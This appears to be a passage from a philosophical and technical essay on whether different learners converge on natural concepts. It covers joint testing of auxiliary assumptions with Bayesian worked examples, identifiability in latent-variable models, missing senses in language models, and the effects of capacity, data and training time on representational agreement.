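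Schupbach's formal proof assumes that the new result is almost certain if the hypothesis is true. Lehtinen objects that researchers could be this confident only if they already thought the change to the model or experiment was irrelevant, and then they would learn almost nothing from the test. This seems too strong for experiments. A researcher can be nearly certain of one outcome if the hypothesis is true and of the opposite outcome if its rival is true, and so be unsure which will happen. A result also doesn't have to be nearly certain under a hypothesis to support it. By Bayes' theorem, it only has to be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

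Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brown's experiments but doubts that it extends to most models. The motion of pollen is an event in the world that moving molecules can explain. But a model's result is a fact about the model, and the corresponding fact about the world can explain that result only if the model tracks the world reliably. Similarly, a concept's naturalness doesn't by itself explain why a particular trained network has it.

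### The joint-testing problem

To predict that a comparison will find a natural concept in both learners, we must assume at least that nothing went wrong with the learners' observations, their capacity, elicitation, encoding or the similarity measure. A disagreement therefore shows only that the concept is unnatural or that at least one of these assumptions is false.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and Quine, who also worried about models with identical predictions. It doesn't entitle researchers to blame whichever assumption they like. Wimsatt cites the philosopher Clark Glymour's advice to test each hypothesis in several ways, each relying on a different set of other hypotheses. For example, if a probe can't find a concept in a network, but the network passes a behavioural test that it could pass only by using the concept, the probe is at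 fault, not the network's capacity.

### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show how much the auxiliary assumptions matter. Suppose that, before anyone compares the learners, the probability that a concept is not natural is 0.3. If it is not natural, the comparison finds a disagreement with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for learners that share an unnatural concept because they have similar designs or data. If the concept is natural, a disagreement appears only when at least one of the five assumptions fails. Each fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so

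P(disagreement | natural) = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Bayes' theorem then gives

P(not natural | disagreement) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.67) ≈ 0.36.

The disagreement raises the probability that the concept is unnatural only from 0.30 to 0.36, because the learners were likely to disagree whether or not the concept was natural. If controls cut each failure probability to 0.02, the learners disagree about a natural concept with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10. Disagreement then raises the probability that the concept is unnatural from 0.30 to about 0.80.

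| Assumptions with failure probability cut to 0.02 | Probability of disagreement if the concept is natural | Probability that the concept is not natural, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| One | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Two | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Four | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Five | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first control adds only 0.03 and the last adds 0.20, so a study that checks four of the assumptions thoroughly but ignores the fifth loses much of the benefit.

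When the comparison is unreliable, agreement is stronger evidence than disagreement. With all five failure probabilities at 0.2, an agreement would lower the probability that the concept is unnatural from 0.30 to about 0.12. But this result depends heavily on how likely learners are to share an unnatural concept. If similar data raised that chance from one in ten to one in three, neither agreement nor disagreement would be evidence about whether the concept is natural.

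### Correlated failures

The five failures may well not be independent. Poor training, for example, could leave a network without some concepts and also make its other concepts hard to read. When failures tend to occur together, fewer comparisons have any failure. If all five always occur together, learners disagree about a natural concept with probability 0.2, and a disagreement raises the probability that the concept is unnatural to 0.66. If no two failures coincide, their probabilities add up to 1, so learners always disagree about a natural concept. A disagreement then lowers the probability that the concept is unnatural to 0.28, slightly below its starting value.

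Correlation between separate comparisons has the opposite effect. Suppose ten comparisons all find a disagreement. If they are independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense, the probability that the concept is not natural reaches about 0.89, even when every failure probability is 0.2. If they are so correlated that the first result determines the other nine, the probability stays at 0.36.

Controls can share a weakness too. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was what transformed one type of bacterium into another. Stegenga and Menon explain that critics objected to all six because each relied on the same purification method, and the chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein. The objection was reasonable, even though DNA turned out to be the transforming substance.

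Suppose all the controls in the worked example rely on a single set of test inputs, and there is a 10% chance that the set is unsuitable and the controls achieve nothing. The probability after a disagreement then drops from 0.80 to about 0.72.

### When blaming an assumption becomes ad hoc

A defence is ad hoc if its only support is that it protects a claim from an unwelcome result. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros describe a dispute in psychology in which both sides blamed auxiliary assumptions. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate this result. Doyen's team suspected that the original experimenters had known which participants had seen the words. They recruited twice as many participants, timed them with infrared sensors, and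 used experimenters who didn't know the aim of the study. They concluded that the effect appeared only when experimenters knew who was in which group.

Bargh suggested that the replicators were incompetent or ill-informed, and that small differences between the experiments might explain the results. Small differences can matter, but unless someone specifies which ones, this defence could be raised against any failed replication. By contrast, other researchers could check the fault Doyen's group had identified.

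Likewise, someone who blames a network's lack of capacity should be able to say roughly how much larger the network would need to be, and should have evidence for this besides the disagreement. In the worked example, if the concept is natural and the learners disagree, the probability that capacity has failed is 0.2/0.67, or about 0.30. That is high enough to justify testing a larger network but too low to conclude that capacity was to blame.

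Adding assumptions to the list also makes the test less informative. If ten assumptions could each fail with probability 0.2, learners would disagree about a natural concept with probability 0.89, almost as often as about an unnatural one. Neither agreement nor disagreement would then be more than a little evidence about whether a concept is natural. Opponents of natural concepts make a similar mistake if they attribute every agreement to shared training data without saying what kind of learner would be a fair test.

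Someone who defends a concept as natural can reasonably blame a second assumption after the first proves sound, as long as they become less confident each time. If a much larger network still lacks the concept, the probability that the concept is unnatural should rise from 0.36 to 0.39. If checks on elicitation and encoding also find nothing wrong, that probability should rise to 0.49, and only the learners' observations and the similarity measure are left to blame.

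## Concepts that a learner's observations cannot single out

The learner with the black-and-white camera had no concept of "blue" because its observations lacked the information. But a learner can also fail to form a concept when its observations contain all the information about it. Several explanations may fit the observations equally well, and only some of them use the concept.

### What identifiability means

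Statisticians study this problem under the name of identifiability. A model with latent variables gives a probability for every possible observation, and these probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities for the observations. In symbols,

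if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

One of their examples is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who watched the coin forever would learn the ratio but never the mean. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because whether the mean is identifiable depends only on the model.

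Researchers usually ignore differences that amount to relabelling. They still call a variable identifiable if the observations determine everything about it except, for example, its units or which of its two values is labelled 0.

Identifiability is easily confused with presence in the observations and with naturalness. A variable can be present in the observations, in the sense that someone who knew the code could read it off, without being identifiable. It can also be identifiable without being natural.

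### One sensor, then two

Let C be the flip of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Let N₁ and N₂ be independent bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.1. Sensor 1 reports C and N₁, and sensor 2 reports C and N₂, but each sensor prints a single symbol in a code that the learner doesn't know. This is the code for sensor 1:

| Symbol | C | N₁ | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| q | 1 | 0 | 45% |
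| r | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| s | 1 | 1 | 5% |

C is a natural latent across the two sensors, because either sensor's symbol determines C and nothing else connects the two symbols. N₁ is not a natural latent, because sensor 2 gives no information about it.

A learner that has only sensor 1 can observe the symbols and their frequencies but not the two columns in between. Suppose it assumes that two independent bits produce the symbols, with one symbol for each combination. Each bit must then divide the four symbols into two pairs, and there are three ways to do this:

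- p and q against r and s, which is N₁.
- p and r against q and s, which is C.
- p and s against q and r, which is "C xor N₁". This is the value of C, flipped whenever N₁ is 1.

Any two of these bits together determine the symbol, so the learner only has to check which pairs are independent. C and N₁ are independent by construction. C xor N₁ and N₁ are also independent, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not N₁ flips it. C and C xor N₁ are not independent, since they agree 90% of the time. Two explanations therefore fit perfectly, one using C and N₁ and the other using C xor N₁ and N₁. The learner can identify N₁ because it is in both, but can't tell whether the other bit is C or C xor N₁.

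Yet anyone with the table could read C off sensor 1 without error. If a learner had formed the concepts C xor N₁ and N₁, a probe trained on the true values of C could also recover C from them without error, as long as it could compute xor.

The example also shows that agreement among learners is not a reliable sign that a concept is natural. A thousand learners with only sensor 1 could all agree on N₁, which is that sensor's private noise, and disagree about C, which is natural. Neither more data nor a bigger network would show which of the two explanations is right, because both give the same probability to every possible sequence of symbols. A bigger network might favour one because its architecture made that one easier to compute, but the preference would come from the learner and could easily be wrong.

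If the learner also has sensor 2, with the symbols t, u, v and w in the same order as before, it will notice that p and r appear only with t and v, while q and s appear only with u and w. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) gives the general procedure, which is to connect any two symbols that can occur together and then give each connected group its own label. Either sensor alone determines this label, and it is the most detailed variable for which that is true. Here there are two groups, one for each value of C. The learner can now reject C xor N₁, because sensor 2 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

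The ambiguity with one sensor depends on the coin being fair. If C equalled 1 only 30% of the time, C xor N₁ would equal 1 in 30% of cases when N₁ was 0 and in 70% when N₁ was 1. C xor N₁ would no longer be independent of N₁, so the learner could identify C from sensor 1 alone. If C and N₁ were both fair, all four symbols would be equally common and the learner could identify neither bit. C is equally natural and equally easy to read from the symbols in all three cases.

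### Why independence is not enough

Most real sensors output continuous quantities. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, such as separate voices from several recordings of a crowded room. The basic version assumes that each recording is a weighted sum of the sources.

Even this version fails if every source is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a cloud of points from independent, standardised Gaussian variables is round, so rotating it changes nothing. A psychologist who explains test scores by independent "verbal" and "spatial" factors could replace them with their sum and their difference, perhaps calling these "general ability" and "verbal leaning", and fit the scores exactly as well. When the sources are not Gaussian, rotation changes the shape of the cloud, so the sources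 can be identified up to their order and scale.

If the sensors can also distort the mixture in arbitrary nonlinear ways, having non-Gaussian sources no longer helps. Georges Darmois gave the reason in 1952. Given any two continuous measurements, such as height and weight, we can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine weight, so they explain the data perfectly as two independent sources. Starting with weight, or with any smooth combination of the two, would give a different pair that explains the data just as well. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions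 unless something limits the mixing.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the same argument to neural networks. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data, such as the shape, size and position of an object in a picture. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other models produce the same data but have factors that each depend on all of the original ones. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish these models, so the representation it learns must fail to separate the factors of at least one of them.

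They then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple images with known true factors. They used six methods designed to produce disentangled representations, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good networks without using the true factors. This variation is what we would expect if the data did not single out the factors, though unstable training could explain some of it.

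Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be possible in practice. The theorem covers arbitrary models, whereas the real world may have structure that a learner with suitable assumptions can exploit.

### What restores identifiability

Darmois's construction treats the observations as independent draws in no particular order. When observations are ordered in time, that order can supply some of the missing structure. If two sources are independent and each is correlated with its own past, the first must be independent of the second at every delay as well as at the same moment. An artificial pair like height and percentile will usually be dependent at some delay. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, when the correlations over time are strong enough and the sources are sufficiently non-Gaussian, the sources can be identified except for their order and a stretching of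 each one's scale.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) generalises this to any extra variable that the learner observes, such as the patient in a medical study or the country in an international one. The sources must be independent given that variable, and their distributions must vary enough with it.

In the sensor example, whether a change in circumstances is enough depends on which variable it affects. Suppose a learner has only sensor 1 but knows which day each symbol came from. If C is fair on Monday and equals 1 only 30% of the time on Tuesday, then C and N₁ are the only pair that is independent on both days. If the coin stays fair and only the frequency of N₁ changes, the learner still can't tell C from C xor N₁.

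Another approach is to restrict how the sources can mix. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about the mixing alone, such as sparsity, can make the sources identifiable without any extra variable. Some restrictions are too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the mixing must preserve all small distances, only linear mixing (plus a constant shift) remains. If the assumption about the mixing is false, a learner may settle on a unique but wrong answer.

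Several views of the same scene can replace some of these assumptions. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied learners whose views each depend on only some of the latent variables. For example, a patient's X-ray might show a broken bone, an MRI scan damage to the surrounding tissue, and a blood sample an infection. The method trains one network per view. It rewards the networks for giving the same output on views of the same scene, which discourages them from encoding anything found in only one view. It also rewards them for spreading their outputs out, since otherwise they could agree by giving the same output for every scene.

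They proved that the best solution recovers everything the views share, up to a smooth invertible transformation. The proof assumes that each view is a smooth, invertible function of its own latent variables, and that the latent variables have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere. It covers only continuous variables and unlimited data, so the argument for C, which is a single bit, cannot rely on it.

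In a simulation with six latent variables and four views, each view left out a different one of variables 3 to 6. The networks recovered almost all of the variation in the variables that a group of views shared, and almost none in the others when these were independent. Different groups of views share different variables, so comparing groups divides the variables more finely. But variables 1 and 2 were in every view, and the theorem guarantees only that a learner can recover them as a pair, possibly mixed together.

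Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, go further and recover each variable separately, including the private ones. This requires more assumptions: private variables cannot cause shared ones, the causal links between variables must be sparse, and each kind of observation needs some other kind with which it shares nothing. A learner with just two overlapping sensors doesn't meet the last condition. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) deals with learners that never receive every kind of data together, such as one that gets pictures with text and text with sound, but never pictures with sound.

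A learner can identify a variable from several views even if that variable isn't a natural latent. Yao and colleagues allow the private variables in different views to influence one another. When they do, the shared content doesn't account for the whole connection between the views, so it isn't a mediator. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) models each sensor as adding private variation to the shared factor and then distorting the result. Like the hidden factor W behind the Gaussian pair, this shared factor is a mediator but isn't redundant.

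A variable that two views share may not be the one the researcher is interested in. For example, two microphones on the same faulty power supply both record a hum as well as a voice. Karakasis and Saad list separating the factor of interest from such a confounder as an open problem. They also warn that sufficiently flexible networks can make two views agree on the training examples even when the views have nothing in common, so it is important to check agreement on new examples.

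### Learners with missing senses

Language models make it possible to study missing senses on a large scale, because some learned only from text and others also from images. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales with two existing sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is, didn't directly concern the senses or movement. Six measured how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, and five measured how strongly they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body.

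People don't fully agree on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between people as a benchmark. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

They then tested the effect of training on images. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. If images supplied missing information, the newer models should have improved most on scales related to vision. In the human ratings, the scale for how easy a word is to imagine had a correlation of 0.69 with the visual scale, while the taste scale had a correlation of 0.01. The strength of a scale's correlation with the visual scale accounted for about 70% of the variation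 between scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

A missing sense would produce roughly this pattern, but the models may differ in much more than images, and the researchers had little access to the details of training. Some of the results also don't fit this explanation. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, although GPT-4 had no sense of taste either. On the visual scale, Gemini had trained on images but still fell short by 1.79, compared with 2.10 for PaLM.

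Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, narrowed the gap without adding a sensor. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words and tested it on 1,572 other words. The correlation between the similarities among words in the model's ratings and those in human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

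It seems more likely that the model already represented much of this structure, and that the training changed how it used it when giving ratings, than that the ratings taught it the structure. The ratings could count as new observations, since they come from people who can see, taste and move, but ratings of sensation in Dutch contain little direct information about movement words in English. If the model did already represent much of the structure, some of the gap that Xu and colleagues found was a failure of elicitation. Training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which also suggests that the form of the task matters.

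We know which sense is missing in people who were born blind. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. These studies don't show that colour concepts can form without any information from sight, because blind people get some of that information indirectly when they hear sighted people talk about colour. They can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue, or that ripe bananas are yellow. The learner with the black-and-white camera might also form a concept of "blue" if it could talk to the learner with the colour camera.

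Xu and colleagues add that touch and other senses may contribute, and that studies of this kind have often tested only a narrow range of words. Language models can be tested on many more words, but they have read far more text than any person could. So even if a language model recovers a concept from text, a person might not be able to learn it from language alone.

### What closes the gap

If a learner's observations don't single out a concept, adding a suitable sensor should help it learn the concept, but making it bigger should not reliably help. Suppose many networks train on sensor 1 alone, and each is equally likely to learn C or C xor N₁. Half of all pairs of networks will disagree on 10% of inputs, whatever their size and however much data they have. Once the networks also have sensor 2 and are trained to extract what the two sensors share, they should agree.

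An intervention can provide information that would otherwise require another sensor. If an experimenter repeatedly switches N₁ and leaves C alone, the learner will see p change to r and q change to s, and C is the bit that stays the same. In the camera example, someone could photograph each scene twice, with and without a blue filter over the black-and-white lens. Blue objects would darken less than grey ones, so the learner could pick out "blue" from the pairs of pictures without a new camera.

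To find out whether the information is missing or merely ambiguous, one can train a separate model to predict the concept from the raw observations, using the correct answers. With sensor 1, this model would recover C perfectly, so the information is there. With the unfiltered black-and-white pictures, it would do no better than the clues from brightness, shape and context allow. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model might be too small or have too little data.

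When observations contain only faint traces of a concept, it can be hard to tell whether a learner that fails to form it lacks capacity or a sensor. Text includes many descriptions of taste, and a larger model may extract more from them, as GPT-4 perhaps did. But a new sensor can also help a learner that only lacked capacity, by making the concept easier to compute. An experiment should therefore include both a larger learner with the old sensors and a learner of the original size with the new one. If the larger learner forms the concept from many random starting points without new data, the old observations were probably sufficient, given that learner's assumptions, and the smaller learner probably lacked the capacity to use them.

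## Learners with too little capacity, data or training

A learner may fail to form a concept even when its observations single that concept out. The learner may be too small to hold the concept, have seen too few examples, or have stopped training too early. In each case, the difference between two learners should shrink once the limited one gets more of the capacity, data or training it lacks.

### How a small learner drops or merges concepts

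An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer of hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the input from that layer alone. In a linear autoencoder, every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The linear autoencoder with the lowest squared error keeps the directions in which the input varies most and loses the rest.

Suppose three independent factors produce the observations, and two learners have sensors that amplify them differently. Factors 1, 2 and 3 have variances 5, 3 and 2 in learner A's readings, and 5, 2 and 3 in learner B's. Each factor a learner drops adds its variance to that learner's error.

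| Hidden units | A keeps | B keeps | Error of each learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor 1 | Factor 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Factors 1 and 2 | Factors 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | All three | All three | 0 |

A's hidden layer has only two units, and no probe could recover factor 3 from it. The factor still reaches A's sensor, and A would keep it if it had one more unit. Each learner has to drop something because it has too few units, and the sensors determine what it drops.

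The learners agree when they have one unit, disagree when they have two and agree again when they have three, so agreement does not rise steadily with size here. A researcher who tried only the first two sizes would conclude that larger learners agree less.

A small learner can also merge concepts. Suppose height and weight, scaled to equal variance, have a correlation of 0.8. A learner with one hidden unit does best by keeping their sum, which accounts for 90% of the total variance. It then has something like a concept of "size", but it needs a second unit to tell a tall, thin person from a short, heavy one.

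Extra units would not remove a disagreement about an unnatural concept. Suppose A's training also rewards it for flagging inputs where factor 1 is above 1, while B's training uses a threshold of 2. If factor 1 varies smoothly, neither threshold is a more natural place to divide the inputs, and the learners will flag different inputs whether they have three hidden units or three hundred. Both networks represent factor 1, so a probe could learn either threshold from either network, and the experimenter has to compare the flags themselves to find the disagreement. If factor 1 instead formed two clusters, one below 1 and one above 2, the flags would nearly always agree.

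### What a limited observer can extract

Mutual information is a poor measure of what a small learner can do, because it counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces that observer with a chosen set of predictors, V, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

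I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose X is a pair of independent fair coin flips and Y is their xor, meaning whether they differ. A predictor that can compute xor gets one bit about Y from X. A linear predictor gets nothing, because no weighted sum of the flips separates matching pairs from differing ones. But if a network has computed the xor in one of its layers, a linear predictor reading that layer gets the full bit. Computation can therefore increase the usable information about Y, even though it can't increase the mutual information.

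If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations are then equally useful if each can be converted into the other. A researcher who claims that a learner "lacks" a concept therefore needs to say which predictors failed to find it.

Usable information is always about some named target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much structure of any kind an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

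|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, meaning whatever still looks random to this observer. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. An unlimited observer would find only as much information in the string as in the seed, but Finzi and colleagues proved that an observer restricted to practical (polynomial) running times finds almost the maximum entropy and almost no structure. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited observer can simulate every cell, while a limited one does better to learn about "gliders" and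 other shapes that emerge and move around. This fits Wentworth's claim that agents need abstractions to reason correctly with little computation.

Epiplexity measures how much structure there is but doesn't identify that structure. The two autoencoders, which have two units each, capture the same amount of variance but keep different factors.

### The argument that larger learners agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, partly because their capacity is growing. If one representation is the best possible for a training objective, small networks may still be unable to implement it. Each then learns the best approximation its design allows, and these approximations differ. A larger network can implement more functions, so the best representation is more likely to be among them.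 With enough data and good optimisation, large networks of different designs should then all find it.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found more similar representations among those that did well on more tasks. The models differed in architecture, objective and training data, so the result links similarity to competence more than to size.

The argument assumes that there is a single best representation, but the learner with only sensor 1 could use either C or C xor N₁, and the Gaussian pair has a continuum of mediators.

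A larger network can also implement more ways of fitting the same data, so extra capacity alone might make disagreement more likely. Huh and colleagues reply that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that larger networks have a stronger tendency to do so. This is plausible, but convergence then depends on networks having similar biases about what is simple, and those biases come partly from their architecture and training. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to learners trained on many tasks, and accept that each model's capacity and the information shared by the models' inputs may limit agreement.

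### Size

The cleanest tests change a network's size and keep its training data the same. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each size, it measures how far apart five models that differ only in random seed are in their predictions of the next word or word fragment. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike, but the smallest models' did not and ended about as far apart as they had been before training.

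The models agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended up further apart on rare words than they had started. One would expect this if small networks fit the common cases first and have little capacity left for the others. But the study compared predictions, so it doesn't establish that the larger models' internal concepts converged too.

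If small networks just hold fewer concepts, a larger network trained on the same data should contain theirs. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested something close to this on three pairs of models, each pair from a single family. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from an intermediate layer of the larger model to one in the smaller model, then ran the rest of the smaller model on the mapped activations. The smaller model's loss was between 8% and 17% higher than with its own activations, so a linear map can extract most, but not all, of what the smaller model needs from the larger one.

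They also mapped each model's activations into the other model's space and back. The smaller models lost less than 1% in the round trip, and the larger ones lost between 1.4% and 13%. The smaller models' result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wider space can hold any vector from a narrower one, whether or not the larger model represents the same things.

The number of parameters can be a poor guide to capability. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models of EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They scored each model by how well its representations predicted standard features of the recordings. Within families, models with higher scores agreed more with models from other families, but these were not consistently the models with more parameters. In one family, similarity to a vision model rose with size, but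 it rose about as fast when the researchers shifted the recordings in time so that they no longer matched the video. Size therefore brought no clear gain in real agreement.

The kind of capacity matters too. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a network with a fixed memory of 64 numbers on a task that required it to retrieve earlier items exactly, and it failed 99.4% of the time. The errors disappeared when they added one layer of attention, which can look up any earlier input. The new layer gave the network more memory and a new way to use it. Without such a layer, a network could have many parameters and still lack the memory for this task.

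A network with too few units can sometimes avoid dropping concepts, because several concepts can share the same units if few are active at once. For example, two units can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The concepts then interfere with each other, so when one is fully active, the reading of each of the others shifts by −0.5. Sharing units would not have helped the autoencoders, because their three factors all vary in every input.

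Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, extracted sets of such directions from 30 models and found less interference in models with wider representations. This may help explain why wider networks often have more similar embeddings. When a concept shares its units with others in a small network, a probe may read it poorly, so the concept can seem to be missing even though the network represents it.

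### Data

Even a large network can lack a concept because it has seen too few examples. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models that turn text into vectors, and found that the two kinds of model agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones. The pattern fitted noise that falls with the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error in an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements. Halving the noise would therefore take four times as many examples. Frequent words also differ from rare ones in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that frequency is the cause.

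The effect of data is easier to see in scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their inputs were chemical formulas written as text, the positions of atoms, or protein sequences. On materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. The representations of weak models had little in common even with each other.

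On these familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. Two models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than two models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. Models with the same architecture also had similar representations even when their sizes were quite different. The weak models therefore probably disagreed at least as much because of their data as because of their size.

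The researchers then tested the materials models on large, complex molecules unlike most of their training data. Nearly all the models performed badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations all lacked features needed to describe these molecules, and what remained depended mainly on architecture. As with the one-unit autoencoders, the representations were similar partly because they left out so much. High similarity on inputs that neither learner handles well is therefore poor evidence that the learners share a natural concept.

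### Training time

Learners can also agree because they have barely started to learn. In the experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues, models became much more alike between training steps 16 and 256, when they were learning little more than how common each word is. They moved apart from step 256 to about step 2,000 as they began to use context, and then the larger ones slowly came back together. The models' predictions of the text improved throughout. A comparison at a single step would not have shown that the early agreement was temporary, or that some of the later disagreement was too.

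Sometimes a network learns a rule long after it seems to have finished training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p as hours do on a clock. The networks trained on half of the possible problems and were tested on the other half. Many of the larger networks answered every training problem correctly well before they could solve the test problems, a pattern called grokking. Someone who examined such a network during the delay could have wrongly concluded that it couldn't learn the rule, when it only needed more training at the same size and on the same data.

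### When a learner has capacity to spare

In the same experiment, the smallest networks learned nothing useful, and slightly larger ones learned the training and test problems together. Only networks larger than these consistently memorised the training problems first.

For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers, which would take about 43,000 bits to memorise. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising all the answers would need roughly 55,000 parameters. The first networks to master the task were slightly smaller than this, which suggests that they had to use the rule. A large network can do without the abstraction, at least for a while, like the lookup table in the pixel game.

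*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models memorise their training text until they run out of capacity, and only then start using general patterns. But some of Song and Ye's networks had room to memorise everything and still learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye attribute this to speed. Larger networks memorise faster, and grokking, the delay between memorising the examples and learning the rule, tends to begin at around the size where memorising becomes quicker than finding the rule. For the primes 197 and 199, where there is more to memorise, no network size they tested showed this delay in all ten runs.

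Morris and colleagues put capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, over four times Song and Ye's figure, so capacity depends on architecture and training as well as the number of parameters. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, but one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. Large language models therefore can't avoid abstraction by memorising everything, though they can still memorise particular passages. In a smaller domain, a large learner might lack a concept because it has enough capacity to memorise its data instead, and making it larger could delay the concept further.

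### When "it needs more scale" stops being a good answer

Anyone who believes a concept is natural can blame a disagreement on the learners being too small. For the autoencoders this is a precise prediction, because the disagreement must end at three units. For most real networks nobody knows how many units are enough, so the same defence could be repeated at any size, although several kinds of evidence can limit it.

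Task performance is one way to check whether a learner lacks capacity. The autoencoders with two units each have equal errors, but that doesn't rule out a lack of capacity, because a third unit would improve both. It is more useful to compare a small learner with a much larger one. If the small learner already does as well on a wide range of tasks, including some that require the concept, there is no gap in performance for extra size to close.

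Judging whether learners are equally capable requires a wide range of tasks, because a shortfall may not show on a narrow range. Edamadaka and colleagues found that one model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of other strong models. On a more varied set of molecules, one of those other models did substantially better. MACE-OFF had trained on a different dataset from the others, so its shortfall may come from its data rather than its size.

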